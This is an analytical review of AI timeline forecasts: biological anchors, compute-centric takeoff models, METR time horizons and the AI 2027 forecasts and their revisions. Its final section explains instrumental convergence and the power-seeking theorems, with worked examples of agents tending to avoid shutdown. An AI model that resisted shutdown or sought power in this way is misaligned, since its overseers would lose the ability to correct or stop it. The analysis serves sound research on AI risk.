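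Holden Karnofsky, one of Open Philanthropy's leaders, defended the method as a way to bound AI timelines. In *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard but still found the method useful. In Cold Takes' *Forecasting transformative AI*, he wrote that, even with many of the details set aside, developers will probably reach some of the more extreme amounts of computing this century. This claim is much weaker than a median of 2052 and doesn't depend on the weights in Cotra's table, but it does depend on growth continuing for decades and on at least one compute-intensive route working.

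### Which inputs proved wrong

*What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (Davidson, 2023) builds on Cotra's forecast with an economic model that includes AI's own effect on growth rates, which Cotra left out. As AI takes over tasks, it attracts investment and speeds up research on chips and algorithms. Davidson's central estimate was that going from AI that can do 20 percent of tasks to AI that can do all of them takes 10,000 times more effective compute. At his starting growth rate of 2.5-fold per year, that would take ten years. With the feedback from AI, it took about three, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*. His model predicted full automation of the economy around 2040.

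John Crox updated Davidson's inputs in *Takeoff speeds update* (2025). Effective compute had been growing about 12-fold a year, and using this measured rate alone moved the forecast for full automation from 2040 to late 2034. Crox also re-estimated the compute required for full automation, judging that AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5 percent of AI research tasks and working upward from there. This lowered the requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOP, which alone moved the forecast to 2032. Both changes together gave late 2028, and the average across Crox's scenarios was 2030. The growth rate was measured, but Crox acknowledged that the 2.5 percent figure was hard to ground in evidence.

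Scott Alexander reviewed Cotra's forecast in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). She had been close on spending and the price of computing, at a time when few people expected today's data centers. But she had assumed that algorithms would become about 30 percent more efficient each year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. By Alexander's count, effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the expected 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, algorithms account for about three quarters of the gap.

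Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result halved every 16 months, an efficiency gain of 68 percent a year. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years because she thought it would be harder to reduce the computing needed for a transformative model than for a simple benchmark. Progress was in fact much faster than even the unadjusted figure, so her adjustment made the forecast less accurate. Later research found that measured progress differs by an order of magnitude between easy and hard tasks, and image recognition was an easy one.

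If affordable compute starts at 10²³ FLOP in 2020 and grows 3.6-fold a year, the hours-to-days anchor becomes affordable in 2041 and the evolution anchor in 2052. At 10.7-fold growth, the dates are 2031 and 2037. Faster growth makes every date earlier and brings the dates closer together, so the choice of anchor matters less. Alexander found that keeping only the hours-to-days anchor barely changed the dates in Cotra's own model. Critics had spent much of their effort on the anchors, but the growth estimate caused more of the forecast's error.

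A sensitivity analysis could have caught this error, but only if the growth rates had been given ranges that reflected their uncertainty. In 2022, the AI safety researcher Marius Hobbhahn criticized Cotra's model for treating algorithmic progress and the price of computing as single values. The model gave a very wide range for the computing power required, but none for the input that turned out to be most wrong. In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) shortened her forecast, giving a 35 percent chance of transformative AI by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050, partly because AI had advanced surprisingly fast.

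Yudkowsky was right that 2050 was probably too late. He was wrong that GPT models would soon stop improving, and Alexander judged that no paradigm change large enough to undermine the method had occurred by early 2026. But the corrected date of 2030 is still untested. Researchers have checked the growth of the inputs, but the amount of computing power required remains a guess.

### From computing power to prediction error to ability

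The best-supported part of these forecasts is a regularity called a scaling law. A language model trains by predicting the next piece of a text, and its average error falls along a smooth curve as computing power rises:

error = E + k × C^(−a)

C is effective compute, E is the error that remains because text is never fully predictable, and k and a are positive numbers that researchers fit to past training runs. Whatever the value of a, more effective compute means less error, as long as developers increase model size and data in suitable proportions. This directional claim has held over many orders of magnitude of compute.

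The size of the improvement depends heavily on the exponent a. Halving the avoidable part of the error takes about 100 times the compute if a is 0.15, and a million times if a is 0.05. Cotra needed another fitted exponent to estimate how much more data a larger model requires. Published estimates ranged from 0.37 to 1.39, and she used about 0.8. For a model 1,000 times larger, the lowest estimate implies 13 times as much data and the highest nearly 15,000 times. If compute grows fourfold each year, it takes five years to cover that difference.

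Scaling laws for error don't show which tasks a model will be able to do, so forecasters have to estimate that separately. Cotra did so by analogy with the brain, and Davidson by estimating how the share of tasks AI can do rises with effective compute. Neither approach measures danger. Forecasting when AI will be able to design a pathogen or escape human control requires a further assumption about how much effective compute that ability takes, which a good fit between compute and error doesn't provide.

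Effective compute is a simplification, because it treats better algorithms as a multiplier on chips. Yudkowsky did not believe one implication of Cotra's rate of progress, that someone with 2006 methods could build a professional-level Go program using only 8 to 16 times the computing power of AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best players. Retraining experiments by Gundlach and colleagues support his doubt, since most of the efficiency gains they measured came from innovations that help mainly at large scale. If so, a developer whose computing power stops growing can't count on algorithms continuing to improve at the old rate.

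### If computing power grows more slowly

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, worked out what a slowdown would do to the time horizon, the length of task that AI can complete. In their model computing power raises the time horizon in two ways. It allows larger training runs, and it allows more experiments, which lead to better algorithms. They used Jones's equation for the algorithms, with computing power for experiments as the only research input. After a short adjustment,

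growth of time horizon = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of computing power,

where ε is the percentage by which the time horizon rises when training compute rises by one percent, and λ/β is the return to research. They put ε at about 0.45 and cite an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β, which makes the multiplier about 0.89. If computing power grows fourfold a year, the time horizon doubles about every 7 months, in line with the record from 2019 to 2025. If computing power only doubles each year, the time horizon takes about 14 months to double.

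One forecast uses OpenAI's projections of its spending, under which the growth of its computing power slows from about 2028. In this forecast, AI that completes month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033, instead of 2029 as under the simple trend. At 80 percent reliability, the delay is seven years. More demanding milestones are delayed longer because more of the remaining progress has to happen after the slowdown begins.

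The formula requires ε to stay constant, so Whitfill and colleagues tested this assumption on two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The models in each family were trained with nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. The time horizon rose with compute at a similar rate in both families, but the gains leveled off somewhat among the largest models. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider this decisive because they tested only two families. When they allowed ε to fall as compute rises, there was still a delay for week-long tasks, but it grew from two years to seven.

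They also checked the assumption that researchers' labor doesn't matter. If a company's staff keeps growing 1.6-fold a year, halving the growth of computing power cuts the growth of the time horizon by about 45 percent instead of 50 percent. This check covers only human staff. The main model assumes that experiments are the sole bottleneck, which rules out a software intelligence explosion, so its long delays aren't evidence against one.

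"If compute growth slows, progress slows" can mean that progress will be slower than it would have been with more chips, or that it will be slower than it was before. The first claim holds in any model in which computing power helps, unless a shortage leads researchers to find enough better algorithms to more than make up for it. The second is a threshold claim, because AI researchers who improve their own software fast enough could speed up progress even while the supply of chips stagnates.

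### Growth in computing capacity

Forecasts based on computing power usually extend a steady growth rate, but the rate has already changed. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. It attributes the earlier surge to the rush for Nvidia's H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT. The signs of a further slowdown since 2024 are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull between generations of chips.

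Hardware growth alone would close a gap of three orders of magnitude in 3.9 years at the 2023 rate and 7.5 years at the current one. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, the gap closes in 2.4 and 3.4 years, respectively. The slowdown therefore adds one year if algorithms keep improving at that pace, and more if their progress depends on experiments that now lack chips.

Epoch AI also tracks other measures in *AI chip production*, *Largest data center compute*, *AI scaling* and its summary of key findings. The last column of the table counts only growth in computing power.

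| What is growing | Yearly growth | Years to close a gap of 3 orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 7.5 |
| All installed computing capacity, latest year | 2.6-fold | 7.2 |
| All installed computing capacity, since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 5.8 |
| Largest single data center, since 2024 | 3.3-fold | 5.8 |
| Capacity to run AI agents, latest year | 4.6-fold | 4.5 |
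| Training compute of leading language models, since 2020 | 5-fold | 4.3 |

These figures are consistent, because training runs can grow faster than the world's supply of chips as long as leading developers take a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used 20 to 30 percent of the world's AI computing power in 2025. If their computing power grew fourfold a year and the world's grew 2.6-fold, their share would rise from 25 to 100 percent in a little over three years. Well before that, developers would have to slow down or the world's supply would have to grow faster. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* (2026) concludes that continued scaling requires the world to add computing power faster, although the industry's capital spending is already approaching $1 trillion a year.

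A forecaster who extends the fivefold trend therefore assumes either a much larger buildout or better use of the same chips. Either may happen, but the trend alone is not evidence that either will.

### Reaching any finite requirement

If effective compute keeps growing by at least some fixed percentage a year, it will eventually exceed any fixed, finite requirement. This conclusion doesn't depend on an anchor or an exact growth rate. Yudkowsky rejected the dates but accepted a similar conclusion for a different reason. He thought somebody would probably build general intelligence because human brains show that it is possible and people keep making progress toward it.

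However, growth in effective compute does not guarantee that developers will reach the requirement. If effective compute grows tenfold this year, and each later year adds 80 percent as many orders of magnitude as the year before, it will never stop growing, but its total gain will never exceed five orders of magnitude. Developers would close a gap of four orders of magnitude in a little over seven years, but would never close a gap of six. Cotra's model had ceilings of this kind. She capped spending on a training run at about one percent of a large country's output, and assumed that algorithms and hardware would each reach a limit. Whether developers reach the requirement is therefore a threshold question, because it depends on whether the requirement lies below the ceiling.

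It is also possible that no amount of computing power would be enough, because some abilities might need real-world data or practice that computing power can't replace. Cotra allows for this by assigning 10 percent to "none of these is enough", and Davidson's framework includes a similar allowance. Governments could also forbid the largest training runs, so a developer might never do the training even if it could afford to.

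With those conditions, the claim is about as useful as Yudkowsky's joke law that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every 18 months. Even if the law were exactly true, nobody could date the disaster without knowing the current minimum, but people would know that the danger was growing and that waiting would not make it go away. Alexander drew a related lesson from Cotra's error, noting that many people had treated the uncertainty of her forecast as a reason to relax, but its timeline turned out to be too long.

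An undated claim is enough to justify preparations that are useful whenever advanced AI arrives, and rules that take effect when a training run passes a certain size or a model passes a certain test. It isn't enough to determine whether there is time for a safeguard that takes six years to build. If the gap in computing power is a factor of 1,000, it would close in about seven and a half years at 2.5-fold annual growth, but in about five years at fourfold growth, a year before the safeguard was ready.

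## Forecasts that extend trends in what AI can do

Forecasts based on computing power depend on a guess about how much advanced AI will require. Forecasters can avoid that guess by measuring what AI can already do and extending the trend. They need a measure that keeps rising for years, but AI systems soon get nearly everything right on most tests. The most widely used measure is METR's time horizon, which rates an AI by the length of the tasks it can complete.

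### How METR measures a time horizon

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues at METR (2025) assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software. One of the shortest, which takes a person three seconds, is to pick out which of four files is a shell script. Another, which takes eight hours, is to greatly speed up a program for testing trading strategies. The researchers had skilled professionals do most of the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times.

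AI models fail more often on longer tasks, so Kwa and colleagues fitted a curve to each model's results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The chance of success is one half when t = h, so h is the 50 percent time horizon. If h is two hours and β is 0.86, the model succeeds on 80 percent of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 12 percent of 20-hour tasks. The fivefold gap between 24 minutes and two hours is typical, since the 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50 percent ones.

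The horizon rose from two seconds for GPT-2 (2019) to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 (2025). It doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval of 166 to 240 days. Extending the trend to a month of work (167 hours) gave a central estimate of mid-2029, with an 80 percent interval about two years wide. That interval does not account for changes in the trend or differences between test tasks and real work, which Kwa and colleagues considered the larger part of the uncertainty.

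If every measured horizon were ten times too long, AI would need another 3.3 doublings to reach a one-month horizon and would get there just under two years later. Errors of that size are plausible. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's own software as the people who maintained the code, so the length of a task depends heavily on who does it. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the horizon on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check at around 20 times the horizon on METR's tasks. The horizon on tasks picked at random from AI companies' internal work is two or three times shorter than on METR's tasks.

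METR has found similar exponential growth in the length of tasks AI can complete in other fields, but those lengths differ greatly between fields. The upward trend is therefore much better established than any statement such as "AI can now do a day's work".

### The time horizon in late 2026

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) expanded the set to 228 tasks. The table compares the doubling times under the two sets.

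| Period | 2025 task set | 2026 task set |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure hardly changed because METR kept its old estimates for the oldest models. The recent trend became steeper, even though METR estimated it from mostly the same models. With the new tasks, the estimated horizon fell by 57 percent for one early version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 percent for GPT-5.

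METR is also running short of long tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's page of new results, warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable, and a one-month horizon is ten times that. The page lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among the models without an estimate. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, they still had none in October 2026, and reviewers had rejected at least 16 percent of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours as illegitimate. Forecasters therefore lost much of their best evidence just as the trend approached the task lengths they cared about.

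The time horizon may also be an uneven scale. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. They found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while difficulty rises nearly steadily elsewhere. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. AI models passed through the 2-to-30-minute range between early 2023 and early 2025, which may explain some of the fast growth in those years.

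### Two curves through the same points

On an exponential trend, a quantity doubles at a fixed interval, while on a faster-than-exponential trend each doubling takes less time than the last. The next table gives an invented example in which the horizon is now one hour. On the first curve, the horizon doubles every 6.45 months. On the second, the next doubling takes about 4.5 months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

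| Months from now | Exponential | Faster than exponential |
|---|---|---|
| −36 | 1.3 minutes | 1.3 minutes |
| −24 | 4.6 minutes | 3.6 minutes |
| −12 | 17 minutes | 13 minutes |
| 0 | 1 hour | 1 hour |
| 12 | 3.6 hours | 7.7 hours |
| 24 | 13 hours | 150 hours |
| 36 | 48 hours | 40,000 hours |

Over the past three years, the two curves never differ by more than a factor of about 1.3. METR's interval for a single model, Claude Opus 4.5, runs from 170 to 729 minutes, so we could not distinguish the curves with measurements this noisy. Yet the first curve takes four years to reach a month of work, while the second takes two.

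METR reports that an exponential fits its data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, which reaches infinity at a finite date. This is evidence against extreme curvature, but milder curvature remains possible. Growth has been faster since 2023, which a forecaster can read as the start of a steepening curve, a permanent move to a faster exponential, or a temporary burst. The post *METR Time Horizons* treats it as a temporary burst. It estimates recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024, and expects growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) uses a sizable share of computing power and companies can no longer expand it so quickly. Even with this slowdown, its median forecast is three years to AGI.

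### AI 2027 and its critic

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published the best-known forecast to use a steepening curve, alongside a scenario called *AI 2027*. In the scenario, AI takes over coding in early 2027 and becomes superintelligent within the year. The group's model gave median arrival dates of 2027 to 2028 for a "superhuman coder". Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, personally expected it in 2030.

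The model gave about 40 percent probability to a curve on which each doubling of the time horizon takes 10 percent less time than the last. If the first doubling takes T months, the time for n doublings is

T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1.

As n grows without limit, the total approaches 10T. The model's central value for T is 4.5 months, so the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, pointed out in *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* that this date doesn't depend on the starting horizon or the horizon a superhuman coder needs. When one reader lowered the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, a factor of 60 billion, the simulation's median moved only to 2035, and its most likely date was still mid-2026.

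titotal had other objections. The forecasters had set the 10 percent figure without giving it any uncertainty. Their formula for the help that AI gives to research, when run backward, implied a much bigger speedup since 2022 than the 3 to 30 percent that one of them believed in. A graph they had shared as a picture of the forecast did not come from the model at all.

To show how much depends on the choice of curve, titotal drew six defensible fits to METR's data, without endorsing any of them. The two forecasters disagreed about how long a time horizon a superhuman coder needs, so the table gives a date for each requirement.

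| Assumption about the time horizon | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling takes 20% less time | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| *AI 2027*'s steepening curve, with help from AI | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| The pace of 2024–2025 continues | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
| Growth speeds up gradually | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| The pace since 2019 continues | 2031 | 2035 |
| Growth levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

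The first two curves produced at least one wrong date, since mid-2026 passed without a superhuman coder. The other curves could still be right, but they lead to different conclusions about whether one will ever arrive.

Lifland replied for himself and his colleague Daniel Kokotajlo. He acknowledged several of the mistakes, including the misleading graph, and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding them. But he defended using judgment where there was no data and called the model the "least bad" one available. He said its main conclusion, that superhuman coders by 2027 were a serious possibility, still held. He thought even someone confident that the curve has no built-in steepening should give that outcome more than a 10 percent chance if they accepted the rest of the model.

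The two sides also disagreed about whether a time horizon can become infinite. The forecasters argued that going from 100-year to 1,000-year tasks is probably easier than going from one-day to ten-day tasks, because it takes fewer new skills, and that an AI better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. But METR measures the AI's own success rate, not whether it beats a person. As long as an AI fails more often on longer tasks, its horizon is finite, as the forecasters acknowledged in the original forecast. I think titotal was right that neither data nor theory justified this particular curve. Lifland's more modest claim still stands because it doesn't depend on the curve.

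### Four revisions in a year

The group has since replaced the model and repeatedly revised its dates. Its newer forecasts use two milestones. The first is an automated coder, an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The later one is a superhuman AI researcher, at which point a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

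| Forecast | Milestone | Medians |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo around 2030, Lifland 2032 |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated coder | Kokotajlo November 2027, Halstead January 2029, Lifland January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | All authors: likely in 2027 |

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), which presented the December model, put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had. The authors wrote that changes to the model mattered more than new evidence. In their breakdown of a five-year delay, about two years came from expecting less help from AI before coding is fully automated. About a year each came from updated parameters, slower growth in computing power and staff, and counting the computing power that experiments need.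 The old model had also left out the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, which amounts to setting β to zero in Jones's equation.

In the new model, the shape of the curve still made a large difference. With Kokotajlo's parameters and a steepening time horizon, the forecast for the automated coder was 2029. A plain exponential delayed it to 2034, but an exponential with the recent doubling time of about four months gave 2030.

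By April 2026 the forecast dates had moved about a year and a half earlier. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites METR's faster trend and good results from new models as reasons. Kokotajlo also lowered his estimate of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Evidence supported the faster trend, but the one-year requirement was a judgment, since no automated coder existed yet.

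Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knew which time horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to estimate when an automated coder would arrive, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. Their 80 percent ranges were still wide. Kokotajlo's ran from January 2027 to April 2030, Halstead's from January 2027 to January 2050, and Lifland's from June 2027 to October 2070.

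METR's assessment of Anthropic prompted the November revision. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) inferred from the assessment that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times the rate it would otherwise have. Less than three months earlier, a speedup that large by November had a probability of less than 4 percent in Kokotajlo's distribution, the most aggressive of the three. The authors now gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would arrive before 2028.

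A result that had such a low probability under a model suggests that the model was wrong, the measurement was too high, or both. If the overall pace is only 1.3 times the old one, the low end of METR's range, AI's contribution would be a speedup of about 1.2 times, and the model would need much less revision.

### How the predictions for 2025 turned out

*AI 2027* also made predictions specific enough to check. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 percent of the predicted pace, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. They raised the pace estimate to about 75 percent as more data came in.

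The individual results varied. In the scenario, AI's score on SWE-bench Verified, a standard coding test, rises from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. OpenAI's yearly revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted. Its valuation reached $500 billion by October, while in the scenario a leading company is worth that much in June. The time horizon was growing 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the original model, but only 0.66 times as fast as in the mistaken graph.

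The authors assigned these grades themselves, and the overall score depends on how the grades are averaged. The mean over individual predictions was 75 percent, while averaging by category gave 58 to 66 percent. The scenario was right about the direction of change almost throughout, but this is weak evidence for its dates because many rival forecasts also expected better coding tools and higher revenue.

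How much AI speeds up AI research matters most for what happens next, and it was the hardest quantity to grade. In February the speedup was behind schedule, mainly because the authors had lowered their estimate of the initial speedup. In November they judged it five months ahead of schedule. Better measurement probably explains part of that change, so the February grade was less informative than it looked.

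### A model with three parameters

The August update includes a forecast simple enough to work by hand. It assumes that AI's coding speedup, minus one, doubles at a fixed rate. Subtracting one leaves only the part that AI adds, since a speedup of 1 means no help at all. The wait is

months = doubling time × log₂((speedup needed − 1) ÷ (speedup now − 1)).

Kokotajlo estimated that the speedup from AI is 2 today, that the part AI adds doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speedup of 20. The added part therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months, to May 2028. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

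| Speedup now | Doubling time | Speedup needed | Wait | Arrival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 5 months | 20x | 21 months | May 2028 |
| 2x | 3.5 months | 20x | 15 months | November 2027 |
| 1.2x | 5 months | 20x | 33 months | May 2029 |
| 4x | 5 months | 20x | 13 months | September 2027 |
| 2x | 5 months | 32x | 25 months | September 2028 |

The required speedup is the most speculative input, but raising it from 20x to 32x adds less than four months to the forecast wait. The present speedup matters more, and it is hard to measure. A METR study found a speedup of 1.04x to 1.2x, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. The 4x that Anthropic's employees reported is probably too high. Starting from 1.04x gives a wait of 44 months.

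The doubling time has similar problems. The estimates in Anthropic's surveys rose from 1.25x to 4x in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about two months. The authors lengthened it to 3.5 months because one of the models involved was unusually good for its date. Kokotajlo then lengthened it to five months, partly out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower.

Changing the shape of the trend moves the date more than any of these changes. At a speedup of 2 and a five-month doubling time, the speedup is rising by about 0.14 a month. If it kept rising by that amount instead of doubling, it would take almost 11 years to reach 20, in 2037. If some coding work still required people, the speedup might level off before it reached 20. The table assumes exponential growth, which eventually reaches any requirement, so it can't be evidence that AI will do so.

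### Agreement among the methods

In August the three ways of estimating when the automated coder would arrive gave similar dates, and the authors called this a somewhat encouraging sign of robustness. In November they used a wider set of methods to estimate when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth of AI's research judgment | July or September 2027 |
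| Extend the speedup that employees report | mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of work that Anthropic has automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the speedup gained per point on a capability index | July or December 2027 |
| A simple takeoff model by Tom Davidson | sometime in 2027 |
| The full model, keeping only runs with a 1.7x speedup in November | February 2027 |

This agreement is weaker than it looks. Most of these methods use data from one company, Anthropic, and two of them use its employees' own reports, so a mistake in those data would affect several rows at once. In August, the three methods set only the level of effective compute needed for an automated coder, and the same model calculated the rest of each forecast. The same few people also chose the thresholds. They said they had tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, although Lifland had already seen the simple speedup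 model's results. They acknowledged that they might have been unconsciously biased toward dates they already believed.

The methods differ in some of their assumptions. A forecast based on revenue doesn't rely on METR's tasks, and most of the November methods don't assume that automation will speed up progress further. Since the methods still agree, the 2027 date doesn't depend only on METR's task set or on an assumed feedback loop. But they all require recent growth to continue to a level that no AI has reached, so a slowdown in AI progress would probably make them all wrong.

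The last row of the table also shows that one uncertain estimate for an earlier month is enough to change the full model's forecast. If the authors keep only the runs that also had a speedup of 1.2x in May 2026, the forecast date moves later again, because the speedup is then growing more slowly than in a typical run that reaches 1.7x.

### The spread among forecasters

Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, looked at the same evidence and agreed with the direction of the November update, but put the probability of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. Mowshowitz noted that small differences in acceleration can change the dates dramatically, and thought some people were overreacting to METR's report after underreacting to earlier evidence.

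The researcher Ege Erdil gave a much later forecast, a median of 2040 for full automation, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion hosted by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in November 2026. Erdil also gave about a 20 percent chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI better than any human expert before 2029. Erdil's median is later than the AI Futures Project's partly because full automation covers much more than AI research. Comparing the medians also overstates the gap, because three months earlier Lifland's range for the automated coder, a much easier milestone, had extended to 2070.

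The AI Futures Project kept the same account of AI progress through all its revisions. In that account, AI automates coding first and research judgment later, each stage speeds up the next, and more computing power or faster growth in ability brings every milestone forward. The project never settled how strong these effects are. In the December 2025 model, improvements in AI's research judgment were enough on their own to keep progress accelerating in 38 percent of the simulations, but not in the median case.

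The early end of the forecasts also changed much less than the middle. In December 2025, when the group's dates were at their latest, Lifland's median for the automated coder was mid-2032, but he still gave it a 10 percent chance of arriving by mid-2027. By August 2026 his median had moved two and a half years earlier, while his 10 percent date, June 2027, had barely changed. The case for preparing early therefore did not depend on which version of the model was current, although one forecaster's steady opinion is not independent evidence. Mowshowitz similarly concluded that a plan is bad if it fails either when superintelligence arrives in 2027 or when it arrives later.

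## Why most goals favour keeping power, and what that predicts

In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that people could predict some of an advanced AI's behavior without knowing its goals. An AI agent, meaning a system that acts on the world to achieve goals, usually achieves more if it keeps running, keeps its present goals and has more money, information and computing power. For example, the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that a robot can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. The philosopher Nick Bostrom developed the argument in 2012. His instrumental convergence thesis holds that some means help "for a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

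Most of these means are kinds of power, the ability to influence what happens. An AI that seeks power could clash with people who want to switch it off or who need the same resources. Two of the steps toward catastrophe in Carlsmith's argument rely on the thesis.

### One outcome against three

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or continue, which lets it bring about any one of three others. We know nothing about its goals, so we draw a utility (a number for how much the agent values an outcome) for each of the four, independently and from the same continuous distribution. The agent then heads for the outcome it values most. Each outcome is equally likely to be that one, and three of the four require the agent to continue, so it continues with probability 3/4. With k outcomes after continuing and m after shutting down,

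probability of continuing = k ÷ (k + m).

This result requires no measurements. It is the same for a flat distribution, a bell curve or any other continuous distribution, as long as every outcome has the same distribution. That structural assumption represents complete ignorance about what the agent wants.

Training gives us some knowledge of what the agent wants. Suppose the utilities are uniform between 0 and 1, and developers train the agent in a way that adds 0.5 to the utility of shutting down. If the random part of that utility is u, the agent continues only if the best of the other three outcomes is worth more than u + 0.5. This is impossible when u is above 0.5, and otherwise has probability 1 − (u + 0.5)³. Averaging over u gives

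probability of continuing = 0.5 − (1 − 0.5⁴) ÷ 4 = 0.27.

The same agent now usually shuts down. The break-even bonus is about 0.25, so once training affects agents' goals, whether they tend to avoid shutdown depends on whether the bonus is above or below that value.

The real world offers far more than three outcomes, but whether the conclusion holds with more outcomes depends on the shape of the distribution of utilities. The last column of the table uses a Gumbel distribution, which has no upper limit, and a bonus that is just as large relative to the spread of utilities.

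| Outcomes after continuing | No bonus | Bonus, uniform utilities | Bonus, utilities without a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 75% | 27% | 25% |
| 9 | 90% | 40% | 49% |
| 99 | 99% | 49% | 91% |

With uniform utilities, the probability that the agent prefers to continue can't exceed 50 percent, however many extra outcomes there are, because half the time shutdown is worth more than the best outcome it could get by continuing. If utilities have no upper limit, enough extra outcomes will outweigh any fixed bonus for shutdown. The effect of training therefore depends on whether the agent would value something enormously more than obeying, which we can't learn from the counting argument.

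### What "most reward functions" means

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) turned this kind of reasoning into theorems about Markov decision processes. These are simplified environments with a finite number of states, where an agent moves between states by choosing actions and a reward function assigns a number to each state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

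In these theorems, "most" means most of the ways to reassign a reward function's rewards to the states. In the earlier example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 9, 5, 2 and 0 to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them and another outcome gets it in 18, so continuing is the better choice in 18 of the 24. Turner and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, if the paths one action opens include a relabelled copy of the paths another action opens, the first action is favoured in at least as many assignments as the second. This is because each assignment that favours the smaller set of paths has its own counterpart, made by swapping rewards, that favours the larger set. The result holds for any reward function.

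"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" defines a state's power as the average, over many reward functions, of the most reward the agent can get from that state onwards. Suppose each state's reward is drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1, and the agent can choose one state to stay in. Its best available reward then averages 1/2 with one option, 2/3 with two and 3/4 with three. Models of this kind usually represent shutdown as a state the agent can never leave, so an agent that is shut down has only one option. For most reward functions, an agent that cares about its long-run average reward will therefore avoid shutdown if it can. The same reasoning implies that Pac-Man should usually avoid the ghosts, even though most reward functions look nothing like the game's score.

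The probability that an agent keeps power depends on which arrangements developers tend to produce, not just on how many favor keeping it. If nine times out of ten developers manage to produce one of the 6 arrangements that favor shutdown, the agent will shut down nine times out of ten, even though the other 18 don't favor it. Turner and colleagues acknowledge this, noting that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but they add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. They also describe an environment in which gaining power is a detour for most reward functions. They conjecture, but don't prove, that optimal agents would gather resources at other agents' expense.

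*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result from optimal agents to any way of deciding that depends only on the expected utilities of outcomes. This makes the objection that real AI systems are rarely optimal much weaker. The extension also shows that the result has little to do with intelligence. In the four-outcome example, an agent that always chose its worst outcome would continue three times out of four, just as an optimal agent would.

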